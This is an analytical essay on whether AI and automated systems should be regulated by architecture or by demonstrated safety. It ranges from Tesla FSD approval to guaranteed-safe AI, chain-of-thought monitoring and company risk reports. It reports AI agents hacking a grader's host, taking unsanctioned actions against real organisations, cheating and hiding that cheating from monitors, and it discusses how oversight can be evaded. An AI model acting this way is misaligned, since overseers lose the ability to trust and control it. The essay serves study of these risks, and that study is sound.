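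RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* says that RDW compared test cars running the system in Europe with recent Teslas that didn't have it, checked Tesla's data and statistics, and carried out more than 1,000 test runs of its own. The assessment took over 18 months and used data from 1.8 million kilometres of driving. RDW also required monthly safety reports instead of the usual annual ones. By June, nearly 40,000 cars had driven about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands without an incident that RDW considered relevant.

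These distances are enough to compare common events, such as hard braking, but they provide almost no information about deaths. At the American death rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would average about 0.16 deaths in 24 million kilometres, and the figure would be lower on Dutch roads, which are safer.

RDW bases its safety claim on the system's strict monitoring of the driver, so the claim depends on the driver staying awake to act as the safety monitor. NBC News found 43 videos of Tesla owners asleep or distracted at the wheel (Popa, 2026, *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep*). The videos led an American congressman to ask questions, and RDW says the American and European versions of the software aren't comparable. Still, the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety group, has reasonably asked how regulators assessed over-reliance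 "over months of ordinary use, not on a test track".

Other countries' objections were mostly about behaviour. According to Reuters' *Exclusive-Tesla faces EU skepticism over automated-driving tech, records show* (2026), Nordic officials worried about speeding, icy roads, moose, drivers who evade the phone-use checks, and a name that might mislead buyers. Officials could raise any of these objections without having a view on neural networks. Tesla could also fix the speeding without changing the architecture, by adding a simple limiter outside the network to cap the car's speed.

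A more serious problem for this approach is that the evidence is secret, so outsiders can't check a claim of equivalent safety the way they could check whether a car complies with a ban on end-to-end networks. The assessment has been confidential since 2024, at Tesla's request, and RDW's general manager told Reuters, "Trust us on this, we tested it extensively." Popa reports that five countries accepted the Dutch certificate without running their own tests. ETSC's *Questions regarding the Approval of FSD Supervised* asked RDW to publish the evidence that the system improves safety.

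EU countries may vote on approval for the whole bloc on 15 December 2026, according to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026). Approval would need the support of 55% of member states, representing 65% of the population.

### Rules for the most capable AI

Rules for the most capable AI models don't name an architecture either. The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and presumes a model is in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. California's law on frontier models uses a threshold of 10²⁶. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the models that fall under either law.

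A computing threshold measures how much computing is used to train a model, rather than the technique or the result. Like a ban, it is easy to check before a model does any harm, but it also becomes outdated. If better methods halve the computing needed for a given ability every year, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today will need about 6 × 10²⁴ in four years, which is below both thresholds. The European Commission can therefore also designate models trained with less computing, based on their capabilities.

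Once a model is covered, the duties concern risk. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025), a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act, asks developers to decide in advance how much risk they will accept. It then asks them to assess each model for specified dangers, including loss of human control and help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and to report the results to the AI Office.

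OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from 2025, bases its requirements on capability levels. OpenAI committed not to release a model with "High" capability until it had sufficiently reduced the associated risks, and to apply safeguards even during development if a model reached "Critical". Capability is a useful measure because it can limit the possible harm without anyone having to estimate how likely that harm is. A model that can't help design a virus is safe in that respect, however unreliable it is. If a model can, the developer has to argue that its safeguards will work, which again requires showing that failures are rare.

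Capability rules can become outdated as quickly as lists of techniques. In August 2026, after an unreleased model accessed outside systems during a test, OpenAI acknowledged that its framework was outdated and began rewriting it, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company introduced safety cases and a review before a model moves from research to staff use and then to release. OpenAI set these requirements for itself, whereas Regulation 185 requires a carmaker to convince a public authority. OpenAI has also called for mandatory national rules based on capability.

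### What each mistake costs

Suppose existing machines kill 100 people a year and a new technique would halve that. Forbidding it for ten years costs 500 lives. But the regulator isn't sure that the technique is good, and if it is bad, it will double the deaths and kill an extra 100 people a year. Let p be the probability that it is good. If nobody would notice the harm for ten years, allowing the technique saves lives on average only if

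500p > 1,000(1 − p)

which means p must be above two-thirds. If accident statistics would reveal the mistake within a year and the regulator could then withdraw its approval, the condition is

500p > 100(1 − p)

and p only has to be above one-sixth. So a regulator that can detect and reverse its mistakes can afford to approve techniques it has serious doubts about. It may still refuse them, because the public will blame it for the people an approved machine kills, while nobody can name the people a forbidden machine would have saved.

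The calculation is very different for a rare catastrophe. Suppose the technique does halve the ordinary deaths, saving 50 people a year, but there is a small chance each year that a shared fault makes every machine fail at once. The benefit disappears if that yearly chance exceeds 50 divided by the number of people the failure would kill:

| Deaths in one failure | Break-even chance per year | Failure-free years needed to show it is lower |
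|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 20 | 60 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 6,000 |
| 10 million | 1 in 200,000 | 600,000 |
| 8 billion | 1 in 160 million | 480 million |

The last column uses the zero-failure rule at 95% confidence. Running more machines doesn't shorten these times, because the fault affects all of them together. Withdrawing approval after the catastrophe doesn't help either. Using the technique in only a tenth of the machines would reduce the benefit and the damage by the same proportion, so the break-even chance would stay the same. A separate monitor can improve the odds by preventing the catastrophe without losing the benefit.

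This is the best argument for naming techniques, since no record of results could justify approval in the lower rows. But taken alone, it would justify banning almost anything. Nobody can prove that a new technology has less than a 1 in 160 million chance per year of killing everyone, and the same is true of many old ones. So anyone who proposes banning a technique on these grounds should have to explain how it could cause that much harm. No such explanation exists for a neural network in a saw, so a limit on failures makes more sense than a ban.

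## Do very capable AI systems need a different architecture?

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) summarises some researchers' explanation of how AI could cause that much harm if it became better than people at almost every kind of thinking. Developers have to turn what they want into a formula or a score, and the result usually differs from what they meant. Even with a good score, the system may learn the wrong aim. For example, a system that people reward for high ratings may learn to control the ratings. If its aims then conflict with people's, its greater intelligence gives it a large advantage, like that of a grandmaster over a novice at chess.

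A different architecture might avoid the danger of very capable AI if that danger comes from training networks that nobody understands, but changing the architecture won't be enough if the danger comes from great intelligence itself.

### The case for a different kind of system

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, distinguishes "making AI safe", which means building a powerful system and then looking for ways to restrain it, from "making safe AI", which means starting with a design whose safety the developer can argue for. In a statement to a US Senate forum, Russell said developers should have to demonstrate safety rigorously to regulators. He accepts that nobody should deploy a technology that can't meet this requirement. Koch reports in *The men who made AI think it might kill us all* that Russell thinks companies "grow" their systems instead of designing them and haven't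 "the faintest idea" how they work.

The slides *Safe AI* (Russell, 2023) contrast two designs. In deep learning, a single network, trained as a whole, turns what the system senses into what it does. In a knowledge-based design, separate parts estimate the current situation, store knowledge, consider possible futures and choose a plan. An engineer can inspect the plan before the machine acts on it and check which piece of knowledge led to it. However, nobody has built a system of this kind that handles ordinary language nearly as well as a trained network does.

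Russell also wants machines to be unsure what people want. He and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, with two colleagues, worked out the reason in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016). Suppose a robot thinks that its plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 points to its owner and a 40% chance of costing her 10. If it goes ahead, the expected value is

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

If it shows her the plan first and she switches it off when the plan is bad, the expected value is

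0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

So the robot does better by its own standard if it leaves the switch alone. This advantage disappears if the robot is certain that its plan is good, and it shrinks if the owner often judges wrongly. It also depends on the robot having this objective, which nobody can currently confirm for a large trained network.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, are more pessimistic. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) they argue that engineers understand the procedure that adjusts a network's billions of weights but not what the weights end up doing. Training rewards behaviour, and many different inner drives can produce the same behaviour. They compare training to evolution, which gave people a taste for sweet food because it supplied energy. People then invented sweeteners that supply almost none. Yudkowsky raised a similar objection to evolutionary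 programming in 2008, but this one applies to the main method now in use.

Bensinger, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2025), in *The Problem*, conclude that if researchers build superintelligent AI with anything like current methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction". They want governments to ban the development of AI this capable until somebody understands how to build it safely, and they don't recommend another architecture that companies could switch to.

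### A guarantee about the world

Dalrymple and colleagues, including Russell and the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, propose building "guaranteed safe" systems with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world, and a safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, or at least a reliable upper limit on the probability of harm.

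For example, an AI might control the gates of a reservoir where the water stands at 48 metres and the specification's limit is 50. According to the world model, rain can raise the level by at most 0.3 metres an hour, and open gates lower it faster than any rain can raise it. The AI proposes keeping the gates closed for six hours to generate more electricity later. The worst possible rise is 6 × 0.3 = 1.8 metres, so the verifier can approve the plan regardless of why the AI chose six hours. It would reject seven hours, because the water could rise 2.1 metres and pass the limit.

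Dalrymple and colleagues therefore require an arrangement around the AI, not a different architecture for the AI itself. This arrangement is much like the monitor and fallback controller in aviation, but it covers every relevant effect the AI might have. They write that the guarantee would hold even if the AI "remains uninterpretable".

They think testing alone can't provide enough confidence, and compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade. Better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% a decade.

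They also rank world models and specifications by how much safety each would provide if it worked. At the bottom of the first scale, a developer has no world model, or relies on a trained simulator that nobody can interpret. Higher up, human experts audit every part of a model, or engineers prove that it follows from the laws of physics. Specifications range from the intuitions of human judges to a complete account of everything people might want. One option between these extremes is a specification written in logic that uses neural networks to recognise concepts such as "person". This would be practical, but it would reintroduce an opaque component into the definition of what counts as safe.

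The MIT physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro made a stronger claim in *Provably Safe Systems: The Only Path to Controllable AGI* (2023). Even a superintelligent machine can't do what is mathematically impossible, so they want proofs about the hardware and software it would have to get past. Their examples include DNA synthesisers that cannot make certain pathogens and AI chips that stop working outside a permitted area.

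Tegmark also hopes to remove the network altogether in some cases. In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, he describes a toy example in which a program examined a network that had learned to add numbers and wrote Python code for its method, which made it possible to prove that the code adds any numbers correctly. He concludes that AGI, meaning AI that matches people at most tasks, should be illegal without quantitative safety bounds, as drugs are. In *Opening the AI Black Box* (2024), Eric Michaud, Tegmark and colleagues extended the extraction method to 62 small tasks and produced working code for 32 of them. Programmers can already write code for such tasks, which include adding binary numbers, without a network.

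### Bengio's scientist

Bengio's own proposal does change the AI itself. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his colleagues argue that the danger comes from agents, systems that pursue goals by acting. They propose a "Scientist AI" that only explains and predicts. One part generates theories that fit the data, and another answers questions by weighting each theory by its probability. The system has no goals of its own, and more computing power should make its probabilities more accurate rather than make it better at achieving goals.

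Such a system could check the proposals of an AI that does act. Suppose it has three theories about a new industrial process:

| Theory | Probability that the theory is right | Chance of disaster if it is |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.1% |
| B | 9% | 1% |
| C | 1% | 90% |

The average chance of disaster is about 1.1%, and nearly all of it comes from theory C. A cautious checker would use the highest risk given by any plausible theory. If it counts C as plausible, it blocks the process, because the risk under C is 90%. If it ignores theories with a probability below 5%, the highest remaining risk is 1%. Somebody has to choose that cutoff, and a checker that counts every remote possibility as plausible will block almost everything.

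A user can also turn a good predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would best achieve a goal and then taking that action. Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that companies will want to do this, because a system that acts is more useful than one that advises. Bengio's design would therefore need rules about how people use it.

ARIA, a British government research agency, committed £59 million to a programme that Dalrymple led, and Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, with about $30 million to develop the Scientist AI. But by late 2026 neither approach had led to a general-purpose AI with a guarantee about its effects on the world. The most impressive proofs, including those about 123 software libraries, came from Claude, which is the kind of opaque network that the programmes were meant to contain or replace.

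### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Andrew Dickson made the most detailed case against guarantees in *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* (2024). He starts from the fact that proofs apply to symbols. Engineers used formal verification to show that bugs in the Perseverance lander's software wouldn't make it fail on Mars, but they didn't prove that it would land successfully. According to Dickson, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for roughly 20% of the risk. Perfect software would therefore reduce the failure rate only from 50% to about 40%.

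He then argues that the most worrying threats are too complicated to model. To predict exactly what a new virus would do, a computer would have to simulate a human body. In 2022 one of the most advanced simulations covered a single, very simple cell for 20 minutes of its life, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The simulation would also need to know the body's starting state. Google researchers spent years mapping one-millionth of a brain and collected 1.4 petabytes of data. At that rate, a whole brain would need more than a billion terabytes.

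A commenter on the essay objected that this attacks a proposal nobody made. Tegmark and Omohundro wanted synthesisers that won't make certain pathogens, and proving that a synthesiser meets this requirement doesn't involve simulating a body. Its software only has to compare the letters in each order with a list of forbidden sequences, and AI can now help prove such software correct. The commenter is right about Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal, although the proof wouldn't cover a dangerous sequence that isn't on the list. Dickson's objection does apply to the more ambitious aim of Dalrymple and colleagues, who also want a limit on the risk from any sequence.

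Developers can often avoid exact models by assuming the worst case, as with the reservoir. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people this way. A model of a street needn't predict where a pedestrian will walk if it allows for every direction at up to running speed. However, this doesn't work for an AI that talks. If the model allows for anything a reader could do after reading a message, no message is provably harmless, so no chatbot that sends messages could pass. Someone would have to justify any limits the model places on what readers might do.

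Dalrymple and colleagues reply that an AI would need an accurate model of the world to carry out a dangerous plan, so accurate models must be possible. This does little to support their case, because the AI's model might exist only in its weights, where no auditor can read it. They themselves doubt that anyone can make a model of human behaviour that is both readable and highly accurate.

A slightly wrong model can also use up a guarantee quickly. They give a formula for this. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof that the system is always safe in the model supports a probability of only

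(1 − ε)ⁿ

that it stays safe for n steps in reality. Suppose a controller acts ten times a second and its model is wrong at most once in a million steps. A day has 864,000 steps, so the guarantee for one day is about 42%. Raising it to 99% would require a model that is wrong no more than about once in 86 million steps. The formula is pessimistic, because many errors in a model do no harm, but showing which ones are harmless takes yet another model.

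Dickson accepted in 2024 that AI would help with proofs, but doubted that it would help with models and measurements until it was superintelligent, which would be too late. Omohundro, replying in the discussion of *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*, agreed with most of Dickson's specific points but expected AI to become much more sophisticated at mathematics. It has since done so. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, Anthropic used Claude in November 2026 to shorten a machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

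So proving things is mostly no longer an obstacle, but a proof about prime numbers doesn't depend on any measurement. AI can presumably draft world models too, and probably much better ones than Dickson expected. But while a proof checker rejects a false step immediately, only experiments can reveal a false assumption about rain or viruses, and they take time.

Dickson's last objection remains unaddressed. A proof describes a design, but a buyer also has to know that the actual machine matches it, with no faulty parts or secret changes. A customer who uses an AI over the internet can't even see the machine. He expects that guarantees would need continuous physical inspections.

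Guarantees are therefore most useful at narrow physical control points, such as a synthesiser or a reservoir's gates, where people can specify both the danger and the relevant physics.

### The case for keeping the architecture

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training language models on human ratings, gave an early argument for working with trained networks. In *Prosaic AI alignment* (2016), he pointed out that people might build very capable AI with known methods, without new insight into intelligence. If so, researchers should find out how to make those methods safe. They could test ideas on existing systems, and even failure would be useful, because a clear explanation of why the methods can't be made safe would help persuade people to avoid them. His premise has held up well, since the most capable models of 2026 are trained neural networks.

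Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope went further in *AI is easy to control* (2023). They object to the comparison with evolution. The human genome has about three billion letters, or roughly 750 megabytes of information, while a brain has about 100 trillion connections. Genes can't set each connection, so evolution could influence people's values only indirectly, through crude drives and rules for learning. Gradient training adjusts every weight in a network directly. Developers also choose all of the network's inputs, and can copy, edit and rerun the network in any situation they like.

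They are right that developers have much finer control than evolution had, but that control covers only behaviour in the training examples. Suppose that in every example, the answer that helps the user most is also the one that the grader rates highest. A network that tries to help and a network that tries to get high ratings will then give the same answers and get the same scores, so training has nothing to correct, however precise it is. Only examples in which the two aims conflict can separate the networks, and developers have to think of those examples.

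Events in 2026 suggest that this is a practical problem. During an evaluation, hundreds of OpenAI's agents got access to the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how the evaluation was grading them (Kapoor and Narayanan, *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, 2026). In a separate test by Britain's AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic confirmed that in nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations (*An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, 2026).

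People disagree about what these incidents mean. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), looking back on the book a year later, describe groups of OpenAI agents that coordinated to cheat on tasks and acquire resources. Kapoor and Narayanan look for a middle ground between such alarm and treating the incidents as ordinary security failures. The British testers had deliberately enabled internet access, and Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards were off, so the rate of nine in 43 doesn't show how often the model misbehaves for customers. Still, the incidents count against the claim in the title of Belrose and Pope's essay. They are weaker evidence for changing the architecture, since better isolation might have prevented the damage without changing the networks.

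### A safe design that nobody uses

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds of Anthropic says he broadly likes the idea of using AI to write verified software. But he thinks a company that offered only such software instead of generally capable AI would be uncompetitive. If everyone else used a dangerous architecture, the safe one would not protect anyone.

Suppose ten developers each independently have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one does is about 65%. If one of them adopts a perfectly safe but expensive design, the chance falls only to 61%. If all ten adopt a cheap improvement that halves the risk of the existing design, it falls to 40%. This is a strong reason to work on the methods that companies already use.

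Russell and Tegmark have a good answer, which is that a law could make all ten developers use the safe design. Drug companies don't lose business by running clinical trials, because their competitors have to run them too. The calculation therefore assumes that governments won't act, or that some important country won't. But their answer requires a safe design that works. Without one, a law requiring proof of safety would in practice ban very capable AI, which is what Bensinger and colleagues intend.

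### Should models reason in words?

Most reasoning models now write out their reasoning before they answer. Without replacing the rest of the architecture, developers could instead have a model reason in vectors, long lists of numbers that no person can read. People sometimes call this hidden reasoning "neuralese".

Written reasoning is informative partly because transformers have to do some of their reasoning in text when a problem is hard enough. A transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers, perhaps 100, and each layer can use results only from the layers below it. A calculation with 1,000 steps, each depending on the one before, doesn't fit into one pass. The model has to write down an intermediate result, which re-enters at the bottom layer so the next pass can build on it.

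A model with hidden reasoning sends its final vector directly back to the bottom layer without choosing a word. A vector of 4,000 numbers with 16 bits each can hold up to 64,000 bits, compared with at most 17 for a token from a vocabulary of 100,000. The vector can also keep several possibilities open, while writing a word usually commits the model to one.

Shibo Hao and colleagues at Meta tried this in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024), using GPT-2, a small model from 2019. Each cell gives the share of correct answers and the average number of tokens or hidden steps:

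| Task | Written reasoning | Hidden reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 42.9%, 25 steps | 34.1%, 8 steps |
| Simple logic puzzles | 98.8%, 93 steps | 99.8%, 9 steps |
| Logic puzzles that need more search | 77.5%, 49 steps | 97.0%, 14 steps |

Hidden reasoning was much shorter every time and more accurate on the puzzles, but it was worse at mathematics. It is also slower to train, because each hidden step has to wait for the one before, whereas the words of ordinary text are all available in advance and can be processed at once. Developers also can't train it directly on the vast amount of reasoning that people have written down. These drawbacks probably explain why written reasoning became so common, though somebody may find a way round them.

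About 40 researchers from companies, universities and government institutes wrote the position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), which calls readable reasoning a "new and fragile opportunity" and asks developers to think carefully before giving it up. It recommends that companies measure how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour from a model's written reasoning, publish the results, and consider them when choosing how to train a model and whether to adopt a new architecture. The paper doesn't call for a ban on hidden reasoning or commit any company to anything.

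How much would be lost depends on how faithfully the written reasoning reflects what led to the answer. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by adding hints about the answer to questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%. So a monitor that finds no sign of trouble in the reasoning can't rule out that the model did something wrong.

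But a model can easily use a hint without writing anything down. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind found in 2025 that models struggled to keep a purpose out of their written reasoning when the task was too hard to do without it. That is reassuring, because a plan to cause serious harm would probably be hard to work out. It also shows why hidden reasoning matters so much, since models that could reason that way would not need to write.

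Monitoring already helps in practice. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) studied a model that cheated on programming tasks. A second model caught 95% of the cheating when it could read the first model's reasoning and 60% when it saw only the actions. But when the researchers penalised the model for reasoning openly about cheating, it eventually stopped mentioning the cheating but kept doing it. They recommended not training on the reasoning at all. Companies haven't always avoided doing so. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that Anthropic exposed its models' reasoning to grading "quite a lot".

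A rule against hidden reasoning would ban a specific technique, with the usual advantages and drawbacks of such rules. Since every transformer does some hidden computation for each word, the rule would have to set a limit, for example on how many dependent steps a model may take before it produces text. It would also need a test that the text means what it appears to mean, or developers could comply with a model that writes in a private shorthand. The best time to adopt such a rule is while written reasoning is still competitive, because few companies would voluntarily give up hidden reasoning if it became ten times cheaper to run for the same ability.

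### What a review of a trained model can establish

AI companies' own risk reports are now the most thorough public attempts to argue that a trained model is safe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is 186 pages long. In its section on misalignment, meaning aims or habits that a model's makers didn't want, Anthropic makes eight claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they can conceal. Another is that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, which Anthropic supports with its experience of earlier models, experiments in which it deliberately trained models badly, a review of how it trained the current ones, and tests of their behaviour. Anthropic also claims that monitoring and other measures would probably limit the damage.

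Anthropic also says it might be wrong, because models may recognise tests more often than it believes and relevant abilities may change suddenly as models grow. It rated the risk from misalignment "low", up from "very low" in the previous report, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this section in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, thought the risk of catastrophe was probably low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause one. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there was one.

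The reviewers describe their review as "relatively lightweight". They relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions.

For this question, the reason they gave matters more than the rating. Arguing that a model is safe because it lacks an ability, such as helping to design a virus, works only while the model lacks it, so the argument can't show that a very capable AI is safe. This kind of argument may already be weakening. In November, with much more access to Anthropic's data, METR examined the risk that AI would take over AI research. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again found the risk of catastrophe low, but also found it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

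Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, explains that reviewers can't be more definite because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI might try to escape human control, and because companies' claims are too imprecise to confirm or refute. She thinks outsiders should spend less effort verifying those claims and more producing new evidence, and should publish enough of it for other scientists to judge.

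The developers of the strongest models therefore haven't met their burden of proof under Russell's standard. A regulator who enforced it today would have to refuse those models. The regulator would also have to refuse a knowledge-based system or a Scientist AI of the same ability, because nobody has yet built one to examine.
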